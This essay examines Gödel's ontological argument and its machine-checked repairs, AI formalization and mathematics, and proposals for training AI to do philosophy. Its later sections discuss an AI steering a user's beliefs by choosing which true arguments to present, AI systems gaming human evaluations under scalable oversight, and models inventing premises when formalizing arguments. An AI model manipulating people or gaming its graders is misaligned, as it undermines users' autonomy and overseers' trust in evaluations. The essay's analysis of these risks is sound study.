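Leibniz complained that the ontological argument shows only that if God is possible, God exists, and he tried to prove that God is possible. Kurt Gödel followed the same plan in a 1970 manuscript. The American logician Dana Scott transcribed it with small changes, and logicians usually study Scott's version.

The argument uses □ for "necessarily", meaning true in every possible world, and ◇ for "possibly", meaning true in at least one. It has one undefined term, P, for a "positive" property. Gödel said that he meant positive in a moral and aesthetic sense, without explaining much further. The first half needs two axioms about such properties:

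- Axiom 1: of a property and its negation, exactly one is positive. P(¬φ) ↔ ¬P(φ)
- Axiom 2: if a positive property necessarily implies another property, that one is positive too. [P(φ) ∧ □∀x(φ(x) → ψ(x))] → P(ψ)

It follows that every positive property could have an instance. Suppose that φ is positive but nothing could have it. Then it is trivially true that anything with φ lacks φ, because there is no possible counterexample. So φ implies its own negation, which must therefore also be positive, and Axiom 1 rules that out.

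- Definition 1: a God-like being has every positive property. G(x) ↔ ∀φ[P(φ) → φ(x)]
- Axiom 3: being God-like is positive. P(G)

So a God-like being is possible, ◇∃x G(x), and the first half is done. The second half has to get from possible to necessary:

- Axiom 4: a positive property is necessarily positive. P(φ) → □P(φ)
- Definition 2: an essence of a thing is a property that it has and that necessarily implies all its other properties. φ ess x ↔ φ(x) ∧ ∀ψ[ψ(x) → □∀y(φ(y) → ψ(y))]
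- Definition 3: a thing has necessary existence if each of its essences necessarily has an instance. NE(x) ↔ ∀φ[φ ess x → □∃y φ(y)]
- Axiom 5: necessary existence is positive. P(NE)

A God-like being would have only positive properties, since if it had one that was not positive, the negation would be positive and it would have that too, which is a contradiction. Its properties are necessarily positive, so anything God-like in any possible world has them all. Being God-like is therefore its essence. Necessary existence is positive, so the being has that as well, and its essence necessarily has an instance. So if any possible world contains a God-like being, then from the standpoint of that world there necessarily is one. We already know that some possible world contains one. If our world is possible from the standpoint of that world, our world also contains a God-like being, and the same reasoning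 shows that there necessarily is one: □∃x G(x).

### What the computers found

The computer scientists Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo reported in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence* (2013) that Scott's version is valid. Two theorem provers, LEO-II and Satallax, had proved the individual theorems automatically.

Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, records which assumptions each proof uses. The conclusion requires all five axioms and the assumption that if one world is possible from the standpoint of another, the reverse also holds. A model finder had already produced a counterexample showing that the argument fails without that assumption. Anthropic's language model Claude helped write the Lean version, but its reliability hardly matters here because Lean's kernel checked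 every proof and a program found 548 statements identical to the earlier ones in Isabelle.

LEO-II also found a contradiction in Gödel's axioms, as he wrote them in 1970, that philosophers had missed. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019), in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, trace the contradiction to his definition of essence, which left out the requirement that a thing must have its own essence. Nothing could have the property of being different from itself, so that property trivially implies every property and, by Gödel's definition, is an essence of everything. For anything to exist necessarily, something would then have to be different from itself, so nothing could exist necessarily. But Gödel also held that necessary existence is a positive property, and his axioms imply that every positive property could have an instance.

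Any statement follows from contradictory axioms, including the statement that there is no God, so the manuscript proved nothing. Scott had removed the contradiction by adding four words, "that it has and", to the definition. He inserted this missing requirement because it seemed natural to him and, according to *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2022), did not know that he was repairing a contradiction.

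### Modal collapse

Scott's version has a different problem, which is that it implies every truth is a necessary truth (φ → □φ). Logicians call this modal collapse, because the difference between being true and being necessarily true disappears. The American philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel pointed out the problem in 1987, and the provers later confirmed it.

Suppose it is raining in Paris. The God-like being then has the rather artificial property of being such that it is raining in Paris. Its essence implies all its properties, so necessarily, if there is a God-like being, it is raining in Paris. Since there necessarily is a God-like being, it is necessarily raining in Paris. The same reasoning applies to any other truth.

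Kirchner and colleagues remark that one might take modal collapse to mean there is no free will. It goes further than the natural necessity in Kant's third antinomy. Someone who thinks the laws of nature fix every event can still say that the universe might have started differently, but modal collapse rules that out too. A believer who thinks God was free to create a different world, or none, cannot accept Scott's axioms as they stand. Some philosophers have suggested that Gödel would not have objected to modal collapse.

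There are several ways to avoid the collapse. C. Anthony Anderson kept only half of Axiom 1, that if a property is positive, its negation is not. Some properties are then neither positive nor negative, which seems right for a property like having brown hair. He also changed the definitions so that a God-like being's necessary properties are exactly the positive ones. It can have other properties by accident, like being such that it is raining in Paris, and its essence does not imply these. A drawback is that there may be several God-like beings, which differ only in properties that are neither positive nor negative.

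Melvin Fitting changed the argument so that "positive" applies to a fixed collection of things rather than to a condition that different things might meet in different worlds. If it is raining, everything meets the condition of being such that it is raining, so the collection contains everything. The God-like being's essence implies only that the being belongs to this collection, and nothing follows from that about the weather in other worlds. But "positive" then loses its ordinary meaning. Kirchner and colleagues point out that if honesty were positive in this sense, an honest person could not have been dishonest.

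Machine checks showed that both arguments are valid and avoid the collapse. They also showed, unexpectedly, that in both arguments the positive properties, taken as fixed collections, form what mathematicians call an ultrafilter. Among other things, an ultrafilter contains exactly one of each collection and its complement. *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument* gives a shorter version that also avoids the collapse.

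### A paradox in a philosopher's theory

Computers can also find mistakes in the work of a living philosopher, who can then respond. Zalta, who worked on Anselm's argument, has been developing a theory of abstract objects since the 1980s. In this theory, an object can have a property in two ways. An ordinary object exemplifies its properties, as a real detective exemplifies being a detective. An abstract object can also encode properties, which is roughly how Sherlock Holmes is a detective. For any condition on properties, there is an abstract object that encodes exactly the properties that meet it.

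The theory has to exclude some properties. If there were a property of encoding a property that one does not exemplify, an abstract object that encoded only that property would exemplify it if and only if it did not. Zalta had banned expressions of this form to avoid the paradox. While formalising the theory in Isabelle, Daniel Kirchner found that the paradox could return if someone put the forbidden part inside a phrase of the form "the object such that…", which the ban did not cover. Zalta's theory now allows such expressions but no longer assumes that each one stands for a property.

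### Whether to accept the axioms

The contradiction in Gödel's manuscript and the paradox in Zalta's theory are real results about philosophy, and verifying them takes no special insight. Scott's version passed every test of consistency and validity, but it led very few philosophers to believe in God, since anyone who doubts the conclusion can reject an axiom.

Benzmüller reports a companion proof that reverses the assumptions to favour negative properties, and the same reasoning leads to the conclusion that an evil being necessarily exists. Repaired versions of Gödel's own axioms instead imply that no being could have all the non-positive properties. Both proofs pass Lean's checks. Most people will find the reversed assumptions absurd, and they may be right, but they are relying on their own judgement about what is positive.

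Kant's best-known objection to the ontological argument was that existence is not a real predicate, meaning that it adds nothing to the concept of a thing. For example, a hundred real thalers (silver coins) contain no more than a hundred possible ones. Modern logic mostly treats existence this way too, expressing "there is" with the sign ∃ rather than as a property. Oppenheimer and Zalta's version of Anselm's argument still needs existence to be a property, because a thing's greatness is supposed to depend on it, so Kant's objection applies directly to their premise.

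Gödel's argument is harder to dismiss this way because it never treats plain existence as a positive property. Gödel defines necessary existence using ∃, □ and the notion of essence, and the logic permits any such definition. Benzmüller also tested Scott's version of the argument with and without a separate predicate for existing in a world, and the proof works either way. Without the predicate, though, ∃ also covers merely possible things, so a critic can still ask whether the God-like being actually exists.

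Another of Kant's objections holds up better. He warned that a concept may contain no contradiction and yet describe nothing that is really possible. The consistency of Scott's axioms shows only logical possibility, which is weaker. The argument requires that a God-like being be really possible, which it derives largely from the axiom that being God-like is positive. Someone who accepts Kant's warning has a reason not to grant that axiom, and makes no logical error by refusing it.

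### The comparison with mathematics

Mathematicians seldom quarrel over axioms in this way, so a checked proof usually ends the matter, which is one reason AI has improved so quickly in mathematics. In July 2025, OpenAI said that an experimental model had scored 35 of 42 points on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, 2025). By February 2026, OpenAI was trying AI on research problems. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI judged at least five of its ten proofs probably correct, but had changed its mind about another it first thought correct.

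On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Many include a proof in Lean, but OpenAI warned that some results without one might contain errors. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had been formalized in Lean, and OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data.

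The warning was justified. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. These are a small share of the 722, but only a few days had passed, and experts need much longer to read so many papers. Proof assistants catch mistakes like the sign error.

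Formal checking explains only part of the progress. The model that attempted the Olympiad problems wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and former medallists marked them. Mathematics has a standard that competent judges share, whether or not a program applies it. Some developers hope that skill gained on checkable questions will carry over to questions that nobody can check.

### Turning prose into formulas

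Philosophers write in prose, so somebody has to translate an argument into a formal language before a computer can check it. If language models could do this reliably, people could test thousands of philosophical arguments for gaps and contradictions instead of a handful. Nobody seems to have measured how well models translate philosophical arguments. The closest evidence comes from mathematics and logic, where terms have much clearer meanings, and even there the results are discouraging.

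Lean rejects formulas that break its grammar, but it accepts grammatical formulas that mean the wrong thing. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined 145 translations by seven systems that had failed a check for faithfulness, and attributed 132 of them (91%) to real translation errors. Some were true whatever the original meant, or rested on conditions that nothing could satisfy. The 91% is not an overall error rate, because the sample included only translations that had failed the check. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) had models formalise a logic textbook. In one test, every model's pass rate was below 10%, and repeated attempts with feedback corrected the grammar but not the meaning.

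Arguments with several premises bring further risks. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists invented premises, omitted premises and premises that contradict the text, as well as errors that students also make, such as confusing "all" with "some". Another model cannot be relied on to catch these mistakes. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that published accuracy figures are largely inflated because the language models that did the marking overlooked small differences that changed the meaning. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) concludes that no automated system can verify a translation with high certainty.

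Experts have had the same difficulty with OpenAI's best-known result, its solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the one in the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, so the mismatch may be harmless.

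A model that translated Gödel's manuscript and added a clause to the definition of essence, as Scott did, would have hidden the contradiction that LEO-II found. A model that dropped that clause from Scott's version would have made a consistent argument inconsistent. Claude's work on the Lean version avoided this danger because it started from formulas, which a program could compare with the result. With Gödel's handwritten notes, someone has to decide what he meant by "essence" and "positive" before a program can make that comparison.

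## Proposals for training AI where no answer can be checked

A proof checker can reward a model for reasoning validly but not for starting from true premises. Developers who want an AI to be good at philosophy as a whole need another source of reward. They also need some idea of what good philosophical reasoning is, or they cannot tell whether the training has worked. Philosophers call the study of that question metaphilosophy. Most proposals come from essays and online discussions, and nobody seems to have carried out the more ambitious ones.

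### Philosophy as a computation that may never stop

The cryptographer Wei Dai called for research on metaphilosophy long before machines could discuss philosophy. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai (2010) argued that to create a powerful AI that acts well, people would have to either solve most of the open problems in philosophy or understand how they do philosophy well enough to program a machine to do it. He thought the second task was slightly easier, or at least less explored.

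Dai was puzzled that humans can do philosophy at all, since evolution selected our ancestors for surviving and having children. He suggested that almost any mind may have the ability, that evolution may have produced it as a side effect, or that we may just have been lucky. If almost any mind can do philosophy, a highly intelligent machine probably can too. But Dai also described a machine that could be highly intelligent and unable to do philosophy. It starts with a fixed set of probabilities, updates them by the standard rule whenever it gets evidence, and always does what it then expects to be best. If the starting probabilities are wrong, it cannot notice, because it only works out what follows from them.

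Dai (2019), in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, described philosophy as what people do with questions for which they have no established method. He thought it might work on any kind of problem, but very slowly, which would explain why people have mostly used it to find faster methods, such as science for questions about nature and logic for mathematics. Metaphilosophy would be an attempt to find a faster method for philosophy itself. One commenter objected that philosophers are good at asking questions, and at separating out the parts that a science can answer, but terrible at answering anything themselves. If so, an AI that learned from philosophers might get better at asking questions such as whether the will is free, but no better at answering them.

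Dai wrote that, from the outside, philosophy looks like an endless debate. A mathematical proof may be very hard to find, but other people can check it fairly quickly, and that ends the dispute. In philosophy, each argument invites a counterargument, and perhaps no fixed number of rounds would settle every question. Dai compared this to a kind of computer described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary program prints its answer and stops, but Schmidhuber's machine can change what it has printed. It solves a problem if it eventually stops making changes and the final answer is correct, though someone watching never knows whether the current answer is final.

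On this picture, nobody could tell from what the machine has printed so far whether two thousand years of argument about free will have made steady progress towards the truth or none at all.

### Copying philosophers without understanding them

Dai distinguishes two ways to build an AI that does philosophy. A "black-box" system would use the minds of human philosophers as a component, without its builders understanding what those philosophers are doing. A "white-box" system would follow an explicit theory of philosophy, written as an algorithm. Nobody has such a theory. Systems in between are also possible, where the builders have part of a theory. Language models are much closer to the black box, since they learned to argue from text that philosophers and other people wrote.

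Dai gave two reasons why copying may fail. To explain the first, he divided philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and gradually changing how one does both as a result of reading and thinking. A model might learn to evaluate arguments roughly as philosophers do, and developers could then search for the arguments it rates highest. But there are few examples of people coming up with important new ideas, and the gradual change happens inside people's heads. Kant said that David Hume had interrupted his "dogmatic slumber". We have the books Kant wrote before and after, but we can learn little from them about how his way of weighing arguments changed.

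The other reason is that nobody could test the copy properly. If we do not know where human philosophy would end up after another thousand years, we cannot check whether a model would end up there too. A commenter suggested building a series of better and better models and seeing whether they keep agreeing with one another and with groups of careful humans. Dai replied that the models could all fail on some class of problem nobody had thought to test. He preferred to put excellent philosophers and AI researchers somewhere safe, with no time pressure, and let them decide what to delegate to machines.

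His main practical worry is that AIs' philosophical skill will lag behind their technical skill, because companies can train models much more easily on mathematics and programming. He discussed whether this lag is inevitable in a 2026 interview for the podcast of Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. In a January 2026 comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, he wrote that it may be too late to pause by the time AIs are better than humans at most things but still poor at philosophy. He later saw one way out if the AIs realised they were bad at philosophy and understood why that was dangerous. He expected them to lack this insight too, but thought it might be easier to teach.

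A lag in philosophy would also make AI systems harder to judge. People who have watched a system solve research problems in mathematics may reasonably trust it more on other subjects, and its argument about God would probably be as fluent as its explanation of a theorem.

### Philosophy as one more science

Dai's worry depends on philosophy being unlike the subjects in which AI has improved fastest. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, thinks philosophy is much less unusual than most people suppose. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) describes his view and what it would mean for AI.

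Williamson regards philosophy as a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural one. The sciences differ greatly from one another, and he thinks philosophy differs from them no more than that. A philosopher who studies knowledge is mainly interested in knowledge, not the word or the concept, as an ornithologist is interested in birds. Philosophy advances mostly through small contributions from thousands of people, some of them mediocre, rather than through the visions of a few geniuses.

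If this is right, an AI that has mastered the methods of the sciences should already have most of the methods of philosophy. Developers could also have many copies work on small parts of a problem at once, because progress would not depend on another thinker of Kant's stature. The post still concludes, without much confidence, that Dai is more likely to be right.

One commenter objected that Williamson's view of philosophy as just another science doesn't explain why we understand its methods so much less well. Mathematicians have logic and set theory. Science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule for predicting data that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. Both are imperfect, but philosophy has nothing remotely like them. Another commenter answered that a physicist can define the basic terms and get on with the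 work, whereas how we should divide the world into categories is itself a philosophical question. The post's author replied, roughly, that scientists also argue about their categories.

I don't think this disagreement about methods settles whether developers can train a philosopher.

Astronomers and philosophers may both weigh simplicity against fit with what they already believe, but an astronomer's theory can eventually be tested by observation, which gives developers a result to score an AI's answer against. Williamson's view makes it more likely that skill in science would carry over to philosophy, but it gives developers no way to tell whether that had happened.

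AI would look much better if Ludwig Wittgenstein was right that philosophers should clear up confusions in language instead of constructing theories. Language models already clarify and criticise a good deal of prose, and companies have good reason to keep improving them at it. A model that showed people they were using "free" in two senses would be doing philosophy as Wittgenstein understood it, and something close to what Kant meant by a critical answer.

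### Reflective equilibrium

Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in his own name, starts from the fact that philosophers routinely extend a concept to cases it was not made for. Machine-learning researchers have a similar problem when a model is given an input unlike anything in its training data.

One of his examples is the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose someone looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. She believes it is noon, she has a good reason, and it is noon, but most people would say she does not know it. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, who published two such counterexamples in 1963. Philosophers can respond by changing the theory or by deciding that she does know. They keep adjusting both general principles and judgements about cases until the two fit together, and call the result reflective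 equilibrium.

The same method applies to free will. It seems plausible that people act freely only if they could have done something else. John Locke imagined a man who wakes up in a locked room with someone he has been longing to see. He seems to stay willingly, though he could not have left. One philosopher will drop the principle because of this case, while another will keep it and say that staying willingly is different from staying freely. Both can reach a consistent set of beliefs, and the method does not determine which of them is right.

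Some philosophers reject reflective equilibrium for a related reason. Peter Singer argued in 1974 that many of our judgements about particular cases may come from discarded religious systems or from customs that once helped a group survive, so agreement with them does little to support a theory. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay cited Singer and warned against including reflective equilibrium in the definition of the philosophy we want from AIs. Carlsmith had said only that philosophers typically work this way.

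### Doing philosophy our way

Carlsmith calls philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection "human-like" rather than "correct", because he thinks there may be no correct way to extend some concepts, even though we care how they are extended. One of his examples is whether we may use pigs in medical experiments. People with different values will disagree about this, and people who share the same values may also disagree if they develop them differently. Teaching an AI to do ethics may therefore be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it physics.

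Carlsmith distinguishes two things an AI would need: the capability to do human-like philosophy, and the disposition to do philosophy that way even when it could do it differently. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to become capable by default, because an AI that is better than humans at everything would be better at this too. He considers disposition the main problem, because a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would be able to predict how we would extend a concept but might not be disposed to extend it that way. This doesn't fully address Dai's worry about the years before AIs are that advanced, and Carlsmith accepts that getting the capability early could matter a lot.

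How much it helps to make an AI human-like depends on the question. Whether a decision still counts as free once scientists have explained it may depend partly on what we would be willing to keep calling free, so an AI that reasoned very differently from us could give an answer we had no reason to adopt. But God's existence does not depend on how humans reason, and an AI that reasoned about God exactly as we do might inherit our disagreement. Dai makes a similar point against the whole proposal, arguing that since people disagree so much, much of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers would have to either impose their own tradition on everyone else or reproduce the whole range of traditions, and he finds neither acceptable.

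### The example of manipulation

Carlsmith thinks some philosophical mistakes are harmless, such as being wrong about whether a hot dog is a sandwich. He also thinks an AI needs no subtle philosophy to see that it should not kill everyone. He worries more about mistakes over manipulation, because we care a great deal about not being manipulated but have only a rough idea of what counts as manipulation. Brainwashing clearly does, but an emotional speech may or may not.

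An AI that can predict people's reactions far better than any teacher or advertiser will constantly face this problem. Suppose a woman asks it to help her decide whether to believe in God. It predicts that she will end up believing if it begins with the order of nature, and that she will not if it begins with the suffering of children. Everything it plans to say is true, and it has to begin somewhere. Is it manipulating her if it knows which conclusion it is leading her to?

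The AI could ask her how she wants to hear the arguments, but the wording of that question may also determine her reply, and the AI can predict this too. Carlsmith adds that an AI may be unable to ask, either because the situation is too complicated for a human to understand or because there is no time. It would then have to extend the concept of manipulation on its own, in a way that we would accept if we understood the case. He thinks this is urgent because researchers will probably be working with AIs that can manipulate them while still trying to make AIs safe.

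### Carlsmith's methods, and scalable oversight

Carlsmith proposes seven kinds of work:

1. Collect excellent examples of human philosophical reasoning and train on them, especially examples of people applying a concept to a real new case.
2. Train related skills, such as logic, legal analysis, forecasting and sensitivity to language.
3. Have the best human judges evaluate the AI's reasoning, including reasoning they could not have produced.
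4. Use scalable oversight to evaluate work that even those judges cannot assess unaided.
5. Study how AIs generalise, for instance by letting them reflect on their own principles in a contained setting and seeing what they conclude.
6. Develop tools for looking inside a model, to see whether it reasons in ways we trust.
7. Get AI help with all of this.

Scalable oversight means helping a weaker judge evaluate the work of a stronger system. In one version, two AIs debate in front of a human, each trying to expose the other's mistakes. In another, an AI breaks a long argument into pieces small enough for a person to check. If a wrong answer always contains a flaw that somebody can point to, the judge only has to check one small step, however long the argument is. Researchers have tried scalable oversight with weak judges on questions that have known answers.

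This could work for a proof, because the debaters can narrow their disagreement down to a single line. In a debate about free will, they may narrow it down to whether every event has a cause, which is short to state but still hard to judge. The human judge would have to rely on intuition, and another judge might have the opposite intuition. If Dai is right that no fixed number of rounds settles every philosophical question, some debates would also end before the important argument came up.

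In his comment on the essay, Dai called the results of scalable oversight so far underwhelming. He also doubted that human evaluations would remain safe when a superhuman system was trying hard to get favorable ones, and he warned that an AI might look competent while lacking important parts of human philosophy. Carlsmith concedes that philosophy may be harder to evaluate than anything else he wants AI to help with. Someone who trains an AI to predict the distant future can at least grade its predictions about next month. There is never such feedback in ethics, and he notes that even if philosophers reach a consensus, they might be wrong.

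### What the 60% estimate covers

*Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 essay from Forethought, is more optimistic. In it, Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog and was then a visiting scholar at Forethought, gives "maybe 60% odds" that humanity could, at least in principle, create AIs able to work out the correct answers to important moral questions. The estimate covers only whether this is possible. It does not predict when or whether anyone will do it, whether any particular plan will succeed, or whether people will believe the results. It also excludes free will and the existence of God, except where they bear on ethics. Adelstein separately claims, without giving a number, that AIs will probably get closer to the right moral answers than humans, even if they never reach them.

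He argues partly from what humans already know but cannot verify. For example, we know that stars too distant for us ever to see again still exist, and that no leprechaun appeared in the bedroom two minutes ago, made some soup and vanished. He also says that we have some true philosophical beliefs even though evolution never selected us for them. Developers can aim at philosophical competence directly, so he argues that they should be able to do better than evolution did.

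A reader commenting at Forethought objected to the example of the stars. We are confident that they still exist, the reader argued, because well-tested physics implies that nothing special happens at the edge of what we can see, so our knowledge rests on observation. This seems right, and it weakens the analogy, because we have no well-tested theory that implies anything comparable about God.

His more philosophical examples have a different weakness. He claims to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters toss a coin and wake a woman once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? He says one third, but many philosophers say one half, and some of them would also claim to know. He invites readers who disagree to substitute their own example. But people dispute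 whether anyone knows the answers to the questions they have argued over longest.

Bentham's Bulldog also considers whether an AI might need to be conscious to solve some problems, including those about consciousness. He replies that a model can pick up many human intuitions from text, and that if this isn't enough, we should create conscious AIs and ask them. Anyone who agrees with McGinn will doubt that this would help, since humans are conscious and have not solved the problem of consciousness.

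He thinks current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates and worse than doctoral students. At a minimum, he expects later models to become better than the best philosophers at finding objections and stating claims precisely, though they might still disagree as much as philosophers do now. Whatever makes an AI superintelligent may also make it good at philosophy without special training. He is unsure, because better reasoning may only make a set of beliefs more consistent, and beliefs that started out wrong can become consistent and stay wrong.

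### The ladder

Bentham's Bulldog proposes what he calls the escalating ladder plan, in which human philosophers grade AIs on their philosophical skill and developers modify the AIs to score higher. He believes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce, so the AIs should become somewhat better than their graders. Those AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. Graders mark the quality of the reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusion, although a sufficiently absurd conclusion still counts as evidence that something went wrong.

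Small losses at each rung could add up to a large one. If each rung preserved 95% of the sound judgement of the one before, to take an illustrative figure, about 60% (0.95¹⁰) would remain after ten rungs. (The match with the essay's estimate is a coincidence.) At 99%, about 90% would remain. Both calculations assume that lost judgement is never recovered. A later generation might correct mistakes inherited from earlier ones, but it might also have been trained to reward them, in which case the losses would grow. In mathematics, developers could measure the loss by hiding the answers from the graders and then checking the grades against them, but they have no such answers for philosophy.

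The plan also needs graders who can recognise correct conclusions as well as skilful argument. Bentham's Bulldog says it is easier to see that Derek Parfit, the British moral philosopher, did excellent work than to do work as good. That is true, but many people who recognise Parfit's skill think his conclusions are wrong. Training that rewards skill could produce one model that argues brilliantly for God's existence and another that argues equally well against it, with both getting full marks.

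He raises this problem himself, asking whether an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers. He replies that enough competence in biology lets people see that the theory of evolution is true, and that enough competence in philosophy presumably does something similar for moral theories. He adds that if good philosophy took only formal skill, it would be hard to explain how humans know as much philosophy as they do. But biologists had evidence from fossils, island species and eventually DNA. He also suggests training several separate ladders and trusting them where they agree. That would help only if their agreement had a better explanation than a shared origin.

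### Whether we could recognise superhuman philosophy

The reader who objected to the example of the stars also asked why we should believe that people can recognise philosophy better than any they could produce. Bentham's Bulldog answers in the essay that people can do this in other fields and seem able to in philosophy, so it would be surprising if the ability suddenly stopped at some level, though he grants that it might. On Forethought's podcast, Fin Moorhouse doubted that having AIs evaluate their successors would work as well as the plan requires, and he and Bentham's Bulldog discussed whether we could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy.

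The early reception of Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* suggests that human experts may not grade new philosophy reliably enough to train an AI. The first major review, by Christian Garve and Johann Feder in 1782, took the book to be a version of George Berkeley's view that material things exist only as ideas in minds. Kant wrote a shorter book partly to correct them. Garve and Feder were competent philosophers judging another human who wrote in their own language, and they still misunderstood him. Within about a decade many German philosophers regarded the book as a masterpiece, so people can recognise great philosophy eventually, but a training program that needs thousands of grades cannot wait ten years for each one.

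Garve and Feder could have understood Kant's book, but if McGinn is right about some questions, human graders could not understand the correct answers to them.

### Competing rules of reasoning

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the most promising plan may come from Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the consequences of advanced AI. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to follow different "epistemic constitutions", or sets of rules for forming beliefs. One might rely heavily on intuitions and another hardly at all. They might also differ in how they weigh simplicity against fit with the data, or whether they trust intuitions about particular cases more than those about general principles. The AIs would then compete on questions in mathematics, science and forecasting whose answers can be checked. People would ask the winners questions whose answers nobody can check, and trust what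 they say.

This avoids the ladder's dependence on graders, because real-world outcomes determine the grades. It also relies on forecasting, which AI is likely to become very good at. Shulman told 80,000 Hours, which publishes long interviews about global problems, that we should expect it to become technologically feasible for AIs to forecast the future very well, within the limits of what is possible.

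The weakness is that two sets of rules can score equally well on every question that can be checked and still give different answers to those that can't. Suppose both sets require an AI to prefer the simplest theory that fits the data and to look for a cause of every event. One adds that the universe as a whole must also have an explanation outside itself, and the other adds that explanations have to stop somewhere and may stop with the universe. The added rules make no difference to any theorem, experiment or forecast, so the two AIs get the same score. But if asked whether God exists, one would probably say yes and the other no. The same could happen in ethics with a rule that counts animal suffering equally with human suffering and one that does not, since both would predict the same behaviour.

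Kant would have objected more specifically that, if he was right about the world as a whole, the rule of always looking for a further cause could help a competitor win and later mislead it.

Bentham's Bulldog admits that the right way to reason about checkable questions may be wrong for uncheckable ones, and that success in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions. He hopes that a superintelligence would at least be free of common human biases, such as caring too little about large numbers because we cannot picture them. He also suggests combining the views of several winners so that no single set of rules decides everything. But combining views does not break a tie. If one AI gives God's existence a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, and an undecided person learns nothing from it.

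His last defence is that if even this plan fails, it is hard to see how we could ever be assured of the answers. A commenter replied that we can do more than extrapolate from checkable questions, because we can also think about any relevant ways in which uncheckable questions differ and adjust for them. Bentham's Bulldog agreed that the AIs should also have to give the right answers to uncheckable questions on which we are already confident. This requirement would rule out an AI that excelled at forecasting but saw nothing wrong with torture. It would not help us choose between the two AIs that disagree about God, since we are not collectively confident about that.

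The commenter thought even the revised plan missed that we can ask whether the rules themselves are plausible, instead of only counting how often they lead to answers we have labelled as right. Whoever assigns those labels must also already have a view about how to do philosophy, so the plan still depends on metaphilosophy, which it had seemed to avoid.

### Competitions

A 2024 essay competition on the automation of wisdom and philosophy attracted 90 entries. The judges awarded four main prizes, worth $20,000 in total, and ten smaller prizes of $500 each. None of the winning entries solved the problem of training an AI without known answers, but several made the problem more specific.

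Rudolf Laine won the $7,000 top prize for essays arguing that much of wisdom comes from applying lessons already learned from experience, rather than working through the options each time. One judge, the philosopher David Manley, objected that following inherited practices is wise only when one has good reason to trust them. The second prize went to AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, by Thane Ruthenis, which defines philosophy as dividing all of reality into domains that people can study separately. That definition would fit the beginnings of physics and psychology much better than an argument about God.

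Chris Leong compared four ways to train a wise AI: imitating people the developers consider wise, using human demonstrations and feedback, programming it from a theory of wisdom, and giving decision-makers a large collection of wise sayings and stories. The first and third correspond closely to Dai's black box and white box. Gabriel Recchia more modestly proposed building collections of examples for skills such as spotting errors and misleading statements. These are partly checkable, so developers could start on them immediately.

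Two of the smaller prizes went to proposals for helping human philosophers navigate their literature. Richard Yetter Chappell imagined an AI that maps the whole philosophical literature and shows which objections nobody has answered. Maximilian Noichl built a prototype that mapped part of the literature on the philosophy of AI. Such a map would only need to be right about who had argued what, which a reader could check.

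Bradford Saad, a philosopher on the panel, came away more convinced that big theoretical insights into automating philosophy are extremely hard to get, and more optimistic about narrower work. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI research company Elicit, wanted entries that advanced the concepts, reasoned soundly and connected to experiments or working systems. He thought they met between one and one and a half of these three criteria on average.

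The *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026), which Forethought funds, accepts essays on any philosophical topic written mainly by AI. Entrants may submit up to three, each with a report on how they produced it. The judges include the philosophers David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. Entries close on 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January. Of the $11,000 in prizes, $5,000 is for creative methods. One commenter hopes these methods will be general ways of making AIs better at philosophy, but expects them to be patches for weaknesses that the AI companies would have fixed anyway.

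## Controlled tests of AI's philosophical work

The judges in that competition will know that an AI wrote most of every essay they read. In the first careful test of a language model's philosophy, readers saw the model's answers mixed with a human philosopher's and tried to tell them apart.

### A model of Daniel Dennett

In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) further trained GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten questions, on subjects including consciousness, free will and God, and collected four answers to each from the model, matching them to his in length but not selecting them for quality. Readers saw all five answers to each question and guessed which was Dennett's, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

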